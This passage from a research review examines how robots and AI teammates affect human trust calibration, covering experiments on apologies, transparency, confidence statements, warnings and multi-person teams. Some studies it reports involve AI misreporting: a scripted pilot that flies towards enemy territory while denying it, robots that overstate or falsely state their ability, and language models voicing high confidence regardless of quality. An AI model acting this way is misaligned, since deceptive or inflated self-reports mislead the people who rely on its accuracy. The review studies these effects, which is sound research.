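Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021), in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, tested whether people respond to accurate statements about what a robot can do when, unlike repair messages, they come before each difficult attempt. Thirty-two people wore headsets that showed a virtual robot arm removing screws from car batteries. They first worked with a silent robot. Then half worked with an arm that could remove rusty screws and half with one that couldn't. Before each rusty screw, the arm said "I can" or "I cannot", correctly in one run and incorrectly in the other. The table gives average trust on a seven-point scale.

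| Robot | Silent | Correct statements | Incorrect statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could remove rusty screws | 5.81 | 5.62 | 4.50 |
| Couldn't remove rusty screws | 3.25 | 4.88 | 4.19 |

Correct statements significantly raised trust in the failing robot but not in the working one. Alhaji and colleagues conclude that robots need to speak only when they predict a failure. But trust in the failing robot also rose, though not significantly, when its statements were false. Everyone had met the silent version first, so familiarity with the robot may explain part of both increases.

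It is also unclear whether the increase made trust more accurate. A robot that says "I cannot" and then fails is useless for rusty screws, but its warnings are reliable, and a single rating of overall trust can't separate trust in its ability from trust in its warnings. Participants had to let the robot try even after it said it couldn't, so their behaviour doesn't show whether their trust became more accurate either.

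The researchers also suggest that deliberately incorrect statements could lower trust that is too high. Their results count against this, because false statements reduced trust only in the robot that could do the job, not in the one that couldn't.

### Can a machine be sorry?

One objection is that a robot can't sincerely apologise because it feels no remorse. If Ryan is right that machines have no goodwill, any trust a robot regains by seeming sorry is misplaced. The objection is stronger if apologies work because the robot seems sorry. Kox and colleagues think a feeling of sincerity mattered most in their experiment. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, similarly suggest that some repairs may work better on people who believe robots can experience emotion.

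*AI apology*, a review of research on apologies by AI systems, notes that people use apologies to exchange information as well as to express feelings. If a robot says, "My lens is scratched and nobody has replaced it," a technician can check whether that is true, regardless of whether the robot feels sorry.

This is a better defence of the explanation than of the apology. But when a recorded announcement apologises for a late train, passengers take the apology as coming from the railway company, not the loudspeaker, and listen for the new arrival time. People could likewise take a robot's apology as a courtesy from whoever runs it.

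*Would You Trust Me Now?* found that people who were generally more trusting were more receptive to a robot's apologies. If such people already trust a faulty robot too much, an apology that doesn't mention the fault could make them trust it even more.

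## Which messages make trust more accurate?

Besides apologizing after a failure, a robot can give its teammate information in advance, so that the person knows which jobs to hand over and which to check. It can announce what it is about to do, explain a decision, state how confident it is, say what it can't do, or warn that conditions have become too difficult for it.

Messages can make trust more accurate only if they differ depending on whether the robot is right or wrong. A robot that says "I'm fairly sure" about every room may sound modest, but it doesn't help anyone choose between rooms.

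### Three levels of transparency

In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which sorts the information a robot or software agent should convey into three levels. The levels draw on Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what will happen next. The examples below are for a search robot.

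| Level | What the robot conveys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | "I'm going to the stairwell next." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints on its plan | "Rubble blocks the corridor, so the stairs are quicker." |
| 3 | Likely results, the chance of success and any uncertainty | "There's smoke on the stairs, so I may miss someone lying down." |

Announcing intent belongs to level 1, and explaining a decision belongs to level 2. Statements about confidence, limits and difficult conditions belong to level 3 because they concern how well the robot is likely to perform.

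The first two levels can also help people catch mistakes. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which reviews research on the model, gives the example of an agent that lists three constraints behind its plan. A person who knows from an intelligence report that one constraint doesn't matter can tell the agent to ignore it. If the agent gave only its plan, the person might not realise there was a better one.

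The review describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which students accepted or rejected an agent's plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. The students were best at accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones when the agent gave information at all three levels, and they took no longer to decide. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, people worked with a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for soldiers. They understood the mule's reasoning better, predicted its future state better and trusted it more when it gave information at all three levels than when it gave only the first two. The students' better decisions are stronger evidence of calibration than the higher trust in the mule.

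Results were mixed on whether communicating uncertainty helps. Telling people how uncertain the mule was brought no further benefit. But in Stowers and colleagues' repeat of the planning experiment, people performed best when the agent included its uncertainty, although they took longer to respond. All of these experiments added each level to the ones below it, so we can't tell whether level 3 would work as well alone. This matters because a robot in an emergency, such as a building fire, may have time for only one sentence.

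### A scout with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested explanations from robots of different ability, which is necessary for studying calibration. Participants worked online with a simulated robot scout on three missions, searching eight buildings in a town on each. The robot scanned each building for gunmen and dangerous substances and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on or take off, but anyone who met danger without it died in the simulation, and the team had to search the whole town again.

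The high-ability robot was always right. The low-ability robot had a faulty camera that could miss gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Some robots gave only their verdict, while others added a confidence level, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment." A third group described what their sensors had detected, for example that the camera had shown no gunmen and the microphone had picked up a friendly conversation.

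Wang and colleagues analysed data from 140 people, each of whom worked with one of the six robots. Trust here means trust in the robot's ability, measured on a seven-point scale.

| Robot | Message | Trust | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | Verdict only | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Low ability | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
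| Low ability | Observations | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| High ability | Verdict only | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| High ability | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| High ability | Observations | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

With the low-ability robot, both kinds of explanation significantly increased trust, correct decisions and mission success, and neither was significantly better than the other. With the high-ability robot, explanations did not significantly change any of these. Wang and colleagues suggest that people had no reason to study the explanations of a robot that was never wrong.

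#### Good advice and bad advice

Explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the low-ability robot's advice, even though they made many more correct decisions. Separating its good advice from its bad advice shows how this could happen. Wang and colleagues give the robot's error rate as 16.7%. Let a be the share of all decisions in which a person followed correct advice, and b the share in which they followed wrong advice. Ignoring wrong advice is also a correct decision, so:

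advice followed = a + b

correct decisions = a + (16.7% − b)

If the low-ability robot was wrong equally often in all three groups, the averages above imply roughly the following.

| Message from the low-ability robot | Share of correct advice followed | Share of wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 78% | 57% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |
| Observations | 91% | 34% |

These estimates suggest that explanations led people to follow more of the robot's good advice and less of its bad advice. Without explanations, people were right 71.9% of the time, below the 83.3% they would have achieved by always following its advice.

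The trust ratings are harder to interpret. People trusted the low-ability robot with confidence messages, which had a faulty camera, about as much as the high-ability one, which was always right (6.15 against 6.18). Wang and colleagues think people may have trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. Research on the SAT model suggests that people can also come to trust a robot's knowledge of its own limits. Such trust is reasonable while the robot keeps giving explanations, but it would be much too high if a bad radio link cut the robot's reports to "safe" or "dangerous".

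Confidence messages worked here because the faulty camera sometimes disagreed with the other sensors, which lowered the robot's confidence when it made mistakes. People could therefore learn a simple rule, such as putting on the gear whenever confidence fell below 75%. People who heard the robot's observations could also work out which sensor was broken. Those who heard only percentages couldn't, but they still felt that they understood how the robot made its decisions.

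### When the robot is wrong about itself

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes an experiment in which a robot sometimes misreported its own ability. The 155 participants guided a simulated robot past craters, either by steering it themselves or by letting it drive. Before some of the trips, the robot rated its confidence from "very bad" to "very good". It based the rating on 100 simulations of the trip for some participants and chose it at random for others.

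Teams failed less often with the calculated ratings than with no rating, though people who saw a rating also abandoned more trips. People steered more when the robot reported low confidence and less when it reported high confidence, but they tended to do this whether or not the rating was accurate. The calculated ratings raised trust scores only slightly, and not significantly, even though people were clearly using them.

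#### "I am 90% sure"

Suppose a robot searches rooms and says "I am 90% sure" every time, but is right only 70% of the time. Its teammate is right 80% of the time working alone. If the teammate believes the robot, they will follow its advice, because 90% is better than 80%, and will judge 70 of every 100 rooms correctly instead of 80.

The human teammate may take a while to notice that the robot has overstated its accuracy. A robot that is right 70% of the time has about a 38% chance of getting at least eight of its first ten rooms right, which would seem consistent with its claim.

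Overconfident statements can still be useful if the robot states higher confidence when it is more accurate. Suppose a second robot says "95% sure" about half the rooms and is correct for 90% of them, and says "85% sure" about the other half and is correct for only 50%. Like the first robot, it averages 90% confidence and 70% accuracy.

| Robot | Person believes the robot | Person knows how accurate each statement is |
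|---|---|---|
| Always says "90% sure" | 70% right | 80% right |
| Says "95% sure" or "85% sure" | 70% right | 85% right |

A person who knows the first robot's record should ignore its advice and search every room themselves. They should follow the second robot's advice when it says "95% sure" and search the room themselves when it says "85% sure".

People can learn to make this kind of correction. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants each completed 50 trials in which they saw an AI system's stated confidence, judged whether its answer was right, and immediately found out. Those with an overconfident system initially accepted 62% of its wrong answers, but only 19% by the last ten trials. Learning was much harder when high confidence meant that the answer was more likely to be wrong. In that group, 44% still judged correctly no more than 60% of the time late in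 the experiment.

These conditions favoured learning. The system's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal participant could have been right 97% of the time. Participants also got feedback after every answer, which a firefighter working with a search robot would not get.

A robot's stated confidence may also affect how people judge themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moves towards an AI system's stated confidence. This can help overconfident people if the system is less confident than they are. But an overconfident robot could make its teammate overconfident too, and the person would then misjudge both the robot's ability and their own when deciding which to rely on.

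#### Confidence from a language model

Wang and colleagues' scout calculated its confidence from a model of its sensors. A robot that speaks through a language model might instead generate "I'm 90% sure" the way it generates any other sentence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes 2023 research in which language models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. Models have improved greatly since then, but *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites newer evidence that their hedging still doesn't reliably reflect their internal confidence.

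According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), stating confidence as a percentage can help people calibrate their trust, but people may find percentages difficult to interpret and use. In research on chatbots, people reacted very differently depending on how the software's uncertainty was worded. These findings come from text, but Pineda and colleagues' talkative robot arm shows that a robot with a language model can also make unfounded claims. A safer design would calculate confidence from the robot's sensors and past results, and use the language model only to put the figure into words.

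#### Showing doubt in public and through movement

*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) studied how passers-by responded to a city robot that showed uncertainty and asked them for help. In interviews, ten participants said this made them trust the robot more, and six said its uncertainty didn't significantly affect their trust. Trust probably increased because a robot that could recognise its own uncertainty and ask for help seemed intelligent. That is a good reason to trust a robot only if it recognises its uncertainty correctly, since one that asked for help at random might make the same impression.

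Robots can also express doubt without words. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) reviews research in which people read pauses and hesitant movements as uncertainty, and in which a warning signal before poor performance gave them more appropriate expectations. It also distinguishes uncertainty from inability. A robot arm that pauses over a cup may be too weak to lift it or may not know which cup to take. The person should lift the cup in the first case and point to the right one in the second, but the pause alone doesn't show which kind of help is needed.

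### Lowering trust at the right time

Huang and Li (2024), in *Trust dampening and trust promoting*, pair two strategies. Trust dampening lowers trust that is too high. Trust promoting includes raising trust that was too low from the start and repairing trust after a failure. They note that researchers still disagree about how well these strategies work. A warning may lower trust in everything the robot does.

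Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested warnings with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, people could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine an image themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but 50% once a thunderstorm began. The researchers told people that manual inspection was right 75% of the time on average. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability.

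Some participants also received a warning if they kept choosing automatic inspection during the storm. The warning was a short text ("This choice might not be a good idea."), a warning sign, a falling tone or a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes.

| Warning | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Text | 17% | 63% | 72% |
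| Sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People who got the text warning relied on the drone much less during the storm than people who got no warning. The groups relied on it about equally in good weather, partly because the good weather came first, before anyone had seen a warning. The results show that a well-timed warning can reduce reliance on a drone while it performs poorly without reducing reliance while it performs well. They don't show whether people would go back to using the drone after the storm.

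Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups, but the gain from 60% to 72% is plausible. People who inspected the images themselves during the storm were right nearly 90% of the time, so raising the share of manual inspections from 22% to 63% should increase accuracy by about 15 percentage points, close to the observed 12. The group with text warnings did significantly better than the group with none on a measure of how well people distinguished damaged roads from sound ones.

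The software could time its warnings because the experimenters had specified when the drone became worse than a person. A real robot would have to estimate its own reliability and its teammate's, and detect when that teammate was relying on it too much.

#### Giving reasons for doubt only when trust is high

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested a similar idea with an AI assistant that gave both good and bad advice throughout. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from symptoms. Both groups first gave their own answer, then saw the assistant's answer and confidence and could change their minds. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant out of ten.

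The doctors' trust affected how they used the system's next piece of advice. They accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

In one version, the assistant gave a reason why its answer might be wrong, but only if the person's last trust rating was above eight. When trust was high, these explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%, without an equal increase in rejection of good advice. This is better evidence than the drone study that a message can lower reliance selectively, though it comes from an AI assistant, not a robot.

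The assistant raised doubts when people's trust was high, whether or not that trust was excessive. A trust rating of nine out of ten was probably too high for this assistant, which was right 71% of the time in its calibrated version and 64% in its overconfident one. With a robot that was right 99% of the time, the same rule would raise unnecessary doubts. A robot that followed the rule might also have to keep asking its teammate for ratings, because Srinivasan and Thomason found that software couldn't reliably infer people's trust from how they used the assistant.

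### What messages cost

Messages take time to read and understand. The review of the SAT model describes a study by Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensors' accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets but also slowed them down and increased their workload. Mercado and colleagues found neither a slowdown nor a higher workload, so the design of the display probably matters.

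More information can also make a message less useful. The same review describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy with help from RoboLeader, an agent that suggested route changes. When RoboLeader gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people were less inclined to accept its suggestions uncritically and chose better routes. But when it also gave the age of the information, such as one hour, people performed about as well as they did with no reason at all, and they reported more trust. The age of a fog report is relevant, but people may find it hard to know what to do with it, because the fog might have cleared or got worse since.

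People may also ignore a message that is always there. In Okamura and Yamada's study, participants who got no warnings hardly changed their behaviour during the storm, even though the indicator showed that the drone had become unreliable. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, reasons for doubt helped less when the assistant gave them every time. With the overconfident assistant, people whose trust was high did worse with constant reasons for doubt than with none. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, note that good alerts can help people detect hazards, but badly designed ones can lead to complacency or alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because there are too many alerts.

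#### Persuasive explanations

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answers, and 48.8% after also reading its explanations, although their confidence had increased. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments with 301 people, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct.

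The scout's explanations worked better, probably because they depended on what its sensors detected. A language model can argue fluently for almost any answer. Srinivasan and Thomason had one write explanations for every possible answer to their questions, including the wrong ones. The doctors made less accurate decisions when they always saw these explanations. When people saw them only while their trust was low, they rejected good advice less often and made more accurate decisions, perhaps because people who doubted the assistant read its arguments more critically.

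A robot's explanation is more useful if its teammate can check it. "My camera shows no gunmen, but I can hear shouting" gives the person two observations to check. A long argument that the building is safe may give them none, even if it sounds more convincing.

### Warnings from a friendly robot

A friendly manner could make people pay more attention to a robot's warnings, or make the warnings seem less serious. Manor and colleagues' robot dog experiment comes closest to testing this. An incompetent dog's attentiveness led students to follow more of its wrong advice, even though a researcher had warned them all that it might make mistakes.

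In interviews, 68% of the students whose dog was attentive but incompetent expressed high trust in its abilities, while 70% of those whose dog was inattentive and incompetent expressed low trust. Some students with attentive dogs sympathised with its errors, and one said, "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time." Manor and colleagues write that identifying with the dog made people more tolerant of its errors. These students seem to have accepted that the dog could be wrong, but treated this as a reason to forgive it rather than to check its answers.

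The experiment can't show how much the warning helped, because everyone heard it. The warning came from a researcher and didn't say which puzzles the dog would find difficult. The dog got the first three easy puzzles right and five of the six harder ones wrong. A warning before the harder puzzles would have told students when to rely on their own judgement, and might have worked even if they were fond of the dog.

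In Okamura and Yamada's study, people who saw the cartoon drone inspected 37% of the roads manually during the storm, significantly fewer than the 63% inspected by people who read the text warning. The cartoon had no words, so its vagueness may have mattered more than its friendly appearance. The researchers think the text worked best because it referred directly to the person's choice.

Researchers could separate these explanations by having a warm robot and a neutral one give the same specific warning, such as "Check this room yourself, because I can't see through the smoke." Each robot would also need a comparison group that heard no warning. If warmth weakens warnings, people should ignore the warm robot's warnings more often and follow more of its wrong advice in smoke. If warmth makes people listen, they should follow less of its wrong advice in smoke but still rely on it in clear air.

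## What changes when the team has several people or several robots?

A team of one person and one robot has two trust relationships, the person's trust in the robot and any estimate the robot makes of the person. A team of n members has n × (n − 1), because each member can trust every other member to a different degree, so three people and a robot have 12. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, point out that few studies consider teams with more than two members.

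Psychologists who study human teams define team trust as a shared belief that members can rely on each other to do their jobs and will act dependably, honestly and cooperatively. *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2023) proposes that every member, human or artificial, forms beliefs about each teammate and about the team as a whole. Most researchers who study teams with AI measure only individual beliefs, and averaging those can mislead. For example, if a robot is right 60% of the time, and one teammate expects it to be right 90% of the time and another 30%, their average is correct but each is off by 30 points. As a result, the first never checks the robot's work while the second redoes all of it.

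Two people who know how reliable the robot is can still fail as a team if they misjudge each other. Suppose each checks a random half of the rooms the robot has searched, assuming the other will cover the rest. On average, they will both check a quarter of the rooms and leave another quarter unchecked.

Team trust is also hard to measure. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* reports on crews who controlled a simulated robotic vehicle on a gunnery range. Neither performance ratings nor questionnaires captured the whole trust relationship, and the report recommended using several methods together.

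### What teammates tell each other

People who have never worked with a robot may have heard about it from coworkers. Tielman and colleagues call what they have heard the robot's reputation, and note that it matters most when people lack direct experience.

Sharing experience can make trust more accurate. If a robot is right 80% of the time, an estimate based on ten tasks is typically off by about 13 percentage points. Three people who each watched ten different tasks and pooled their counts would typically be off by about 7 points.

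But teammates often pass on opinions instead of counts, and the same event can reach someone twice. In Guo and Yang's running count of successes and failures, a person who starts with a = 4 and b = 2 has a trust of 0.67. One failure that counts double lowers it to 0.50. If two colleagues mention the same failure and she thinks they mean separate ones, her trust falls to 0.40. She can notice the repetition if they give details, such as "It dropped a part at ten o'clock", but not if they only say "that robot is useless".

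A robot's reputation also depends on whom people blame. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies of human-AI teams, reports that people show bias in how they judge AI teammates, particularly when assigning blame for losing a game, and that human players have protected each other in games with AI partners. If people blame the robot for a colleague's errors, its reputation will be worse than its performance warrants.

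### Trust in a team that has just formed

Firefighters who meet two rovers for the first time outside a burning building need swift trust, the provisional trust that people grant at once in a new team with no shared history. They can base it on the rovers' reputation or on confidence in whoever supplied them.

Trust in machines may also start high because it may begin as faith. In *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Cohen, Demir and colleagues describe a theory that trust between people begins with evidence of reliability and grows into something closer to faith. Trust in machines may develop in the opposite order, later becoming tied to how the machine performs in particular situations.

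Swift trust can be as high as trust based on long experience but is easier to lose. In Guo and Yang's model, a newcomer with a = 4 and b = 1 and a veteran with a = 40 and b = 10 both start with a trust of 0.80. After one failure that counts double, the newcomer's trust falls to 0.57 and the veteran's to 0.77. A questionnaire before the mission would not show this difference.

A second robot adds another risk, which is that one robot's failure can lower trust in the other. In the four-drone experiment described earlier, one faulty drone lowered people's trust in three perfect ones. A newcomer who treats two rovers as a single system would trust both at 0.57 after one failed, even though the other had not.

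### A robot that admits its mistakes to a group

A robot can also change how the people in a team treat each other. Sebo, Traeger and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability* with Echo, a small humanoid NAO robot. In each group, three people and Echo played 30 rounds of a tablet game, each building one section of a railway. If anyone's section was incomplete, the whole team failed the round. The researchers rigged the game so that every player, including Echo, failed twice. To make these failures embarrassing, they told participants that children found the game easy.

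In 18 groups, after each round, Echo made a vulnerable comment, which could be an admission, a personal story or a joke. After one failure it said, "Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round." It also told people about its undefeated soccer team. In the other 17 groups, Echo gave neutral facts, such as how many rounds the team had completed. The table shows how often people behaved in certain ways in the rounds that someone's mistake spoiled.

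| Behaviour after a mistake | Vulnerable robot | Neutral robot |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the robot after their own mistake | 84% | 65% |
| Replied to the robot | 18% | 9% |
| Explained their own mistake | 71% | 51% |
| Consoled a teammate | 20% | 13% |
| Laughed together | 31% | 19% |
| Admitted their own mistake | 87% | 87% |
| Apologised for their own mistake | 14% | 14% |

The first five differences are statistically significant, but the evidence about how people treated each other is weak. Sebo and colleagues tested 16 behaviours between people and found significant differences in three (explaining, consoling and laughing together), each with a p-value of about 0.04. With so many tests, one significant result could easily arise by chance. The paper also prints identical test statistics for explaining and consoling, so one set is probably a misprint. A questionnaire on psychological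 safety, meaning how safe people feel taking risks in front of their team, showed almost no difference (5.62 against 5.53 out of 7).

The neutral robot may also have made people uncomfortable. One participant said that its constant reports of mistakes and remaining rounds "really stressed me out". The experiment therefore can't show whether vulnerable comments encouraged people or neutral ones discouraged them.

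#### Adding a silent robot

In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (2020), Traeger, Sebo and colleagues added a third version of the robot, which said nothing at the end of rounds. They analysed 51 groups, with 153 people in total. The study used the same robot and game as the 2018 study and may have included some of the same groups, so it was not clearly an independent replication.

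| | Vulnerable | Neutral | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average talking time per person | 254 seconds | 124 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Total talk to human teammates, all groups | 178 minutes | 83 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Total talk to the robot, all groups | 24 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Inequality of talking time (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

People spoke roughly twice as much in groups with the vulnerable robot as in groups with the neutral or silent one, and most of the extra talk was with each other. The neutral and silent groups talked almost the same amount, so the neutral comments probably did not suppress conversation. Speaking time varied widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of 184 seconds in the vulnerable groups.

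The inequality score measures how far each person's share of the group's talk was from an equal third:

inequality = 1.5 × |share − 1/3|

A score of 0.14 means a person's share was about 9 percentage points from a third, and 0.25 means about 17. Conversation was therefore more equal when the robot commented after rounds, but whether the comments were vulnerable made no difference. In written remarks afterwards, people who had played with the vulnerable robot described their groups as more positive and more fun than the others did, but not more supportive.

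#### What this has to do with trust in the robot

These outcomes concern relations between people and don't show whether anyone trusted Echo by the right amount. Echo completed its section in 28 of 30 rounds whichever comments it made, but neither paper reports how often people expected it to succeed. In the 2018 study, participants rated the vulnerable version as warmer (6.13 against 4.95 out of 9), but how warm a robot seems doesn't indicate how well it lays track.

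Echo's admissions could still have helped people calibrate their trust. Each player saw only their own result and the team's, so after a failure, any of the four team members might have been at fault. Only the vulnerable version of the robot, not the neutral one, admitted its mistakes. Human admissions could also help by clearing the robot of blame, but people admitted their own mistakes equally often with both versions. The extra conversation doesn't seem to have given teams more information about who had failed.

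The study also cannot show whether the teams worked better, because the researchers fixed every team's score at 22 successful rounds out of 30. In a game where teams could improve, a group that is comfortable discussing mistakes might learn faster, or it might spend so long chatting that it misses something.

### Two people and a software pilot

Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese, Nancy Cooke and their colleagues have studied teams whose members need information from each other to do their jobs. Two participants and a software teammate fly a simulated uncrewed aircraft and photograph ground targets. They communicate only by text chat, and the software teammate has no body.

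| Role | Filled by | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Participant | Plans the route and sends the pilot each target's altitude and airspeed limits |
| Pilot | "Synthetic" teammate | Flies the aircraft and agrees altitude and airspeed with the photographer |
| Photographer | Participant | Adjusts the camera, takes the photograph and tells the others whether it is good |

Team members can push information or pull it. A navigator pushes by sending the next target's altitude before anyone asks for it, and a pilot pulls by asking for it. Pulling takes at least two messages, the question and the answer, and works only if the person who needs the information realises it is missing. Pushing takes one message but requires the sender to know what a teammate will need and when. Pushing too much, or too early, can make the useful message hard to find among the others.

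An earlier comparison used real software as the pilot. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, reports that the mixed teams performed as well as all-human ones but were worse at some aspects of communication and coordination. A team can therefore score well despite problems in how its members work together.

#### How the teams coped with failures

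For their own experiment, McNeese and colleagues had a trained experimenter play the pilot, using a restricted vocabulary, while participants believed it was software. Twenty-two teams flew ten 40-minute missions over two sessions, one or two weeks apart. The researchers introduced three kinds of failure:

- In an automation failure, displays of flight information stopped working. Teams overcame 65% of these.
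- In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the team needed, such as a good photograph before moving on. Teams overcame 64%.
- In a cyber-attack at the end of the last mission, the pilot flew towards enemy territory while denying it. Only 41% of teams stopped it, which they could do by reporting the problem to an intelligence contact.

Although the averages for the first two kinds of failure were similar, Cohen and colleagues, who analysed the same experiment, report that teams got better at overcoming automation failures but worse at overcoming autonomy failures. The cyber-attack was especially difficult because the pilot's messages were false. A team that relied on them instead of watching the aircraft's route would have had no warning.

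Trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 out of 5 after the first session to 3.54 after the second. This drop may have been an appropriate response to a less reliable pilot, though McNeese and colleagues treat it as a problem to explain. Autonomy failures occurred in three of the four missions in the first session and in all six in the second. Participants also answered the final questionnaire after the cyber-attack, in which the pilot gave false information about where it was going.

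#### Trust and performance

McNeese and colleagues also sorted the teams into low, medium and high performers, leaving out two that didn't fit the pattern. They conclude that low-performing teams trusted the pilot less than the others, and McNeese, Demir and colleagues repeat this in a 2021 journal article, *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*. The 2019 figures give this conclusion little support. The groups clearly differed on only one question about the pilot, whether people would tell it about their own mistakes. The averages were 3.31 in low-performing teams, 4.35 in medium ones and 3.79 in high ones, and only the low and medium groups differed significantly from each other.

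Performance was more clearly related to trust between the two people. Participants rated how much they wished they had a good way to keep an eye on their human teammate. The average was 4.00 in low-performing teams, 3.40 in medium and 2.50 in high. (These figures follow the paper's analysis, in which 5 means strong agreement, though the paper also describes the scale the other way round.) Distrust may have been a cause of the poor performance or a result of it. The pilot's behavior can't easily explain the difference, since it followed much the same script in every team.

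High-performing teams also came to like the pilot less. Their average agreement that they enjoyed working with it fell from 3.19 to 2.55, and they increasingly felt that they were talking to a machine. They still performed well, though the averages are uncertain because there were so few teams.

#### The same pilot, seen from two seats

Cohen and colleagues found that the photographers initially trusted the pilot more than the navigators did, but by the end of the second session the photographers' trust had fallen to about the same level. The decline was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), but it has a plausible explanation. Navigators mostly sent the pilot instructions, while photographers had to negotiate with it and so saw more of how it responded.

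Two people can trust the same robot differently without either being wrong. A robot pilot might follow the navigator's instructions reliably but negotiate badly with the photographer, so the two should trust it differently. But if they have to decide together whether to let it fly unsupervised, they need to know why their opinions differ, which a single average of their trust would not show.

#### More messages, less trust

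In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues examined pushing directly. Thirty new teams flew one routine mission and then four with failures, again with an experimenter as the pilot. Some teams had received special training, but the analysis combined all of them.

People generally pushed more information once failures began, even though trust in the pilot fell. Navigators pushed the most, mainly to the pilot. People may have sent it more messages because they thought it needed closer direction. Bhatti and colleagues suggest that pushing could measure trust, but that measure would be misleading with this kind of teammate because pushing rose while trust fell.

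The results for trust between people are unclear. The abstract says it increased under failures, while the results section says navigators trusted photographers more in the routine mission. The routine mission also always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the changes.

Bhatti and colleagues define trust in a teammate as the expectation that members will share information others need. But their pilot was scripted never to volunteer information, so by that definition people had good reason to trust it less, even when it flew well. A better comparison would give some teams a pilot that volunteers useful information and others one that waits for questions.

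The result that bears most directly on calibration comes from a 2021 analysis by Demir and others, as summarised by Bhatti and colleagues. Teams with moderate trust in their autonomous pilot recovered better from its failures than teams with less or more trust. This makes sense, since people who trust the pilot too much may not notice that it has misunderstood them, and those who trust it too little may waste time on instructions it has already followed. But moderate trust was best for a pilot with these particular failures, and a more reliable pilot would deserve more trust.

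### What a body adds

These experiments apply to robots only where the lack of a body doesn't matter. Kargarnovin and colleagues' review covers both software and robots. It concludes that human-AI teams work best when people can form accurate expectations, adjust how much they delegate as the task changes, and get information that helps them calibrate reliance without adding to their burden. The review applies these conclusions to robots too, but adds that people and robots share a physical space. Besides dividing up the jobs, they have to coordinate where and when they move and keep each other safe.

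Sending teammates information before they ask for it is probably also valuable when the sender is a robot. A firefighter needs to know about a blocked stairwell whether the warning comes from a rover or from software. But a robot can also convey information through its position, such as by turning towards the stairs, and people in different rooms will see different things. The gap between the navigator's and photographer's views of the pilot could easily be wider in a team spread through a building.

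Kargarnovin and colleagues describe experiments by Bansal and others in which an update made an AI system more accurate but could make the team perform worse, because what users had learned about when the system failed no longer held. This also matters for teams with several robots. Suppose a technician updates one of two identical-looking rovers. The updated rover may make fewer mistakes, but in different rooms, and teammates who can't tell the rovers apart will check the wrong rooms.

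### How much should a robot trust people?

A robot may also need to decide which person to rely on. Tielman and colleagues use the term "artificial trust" for a robot's or software agent's estimate of how trustworthy a teammate is, which it uses to decide whether to depend on them. The table-setting robot mentioned earlier makes this kind of decision.

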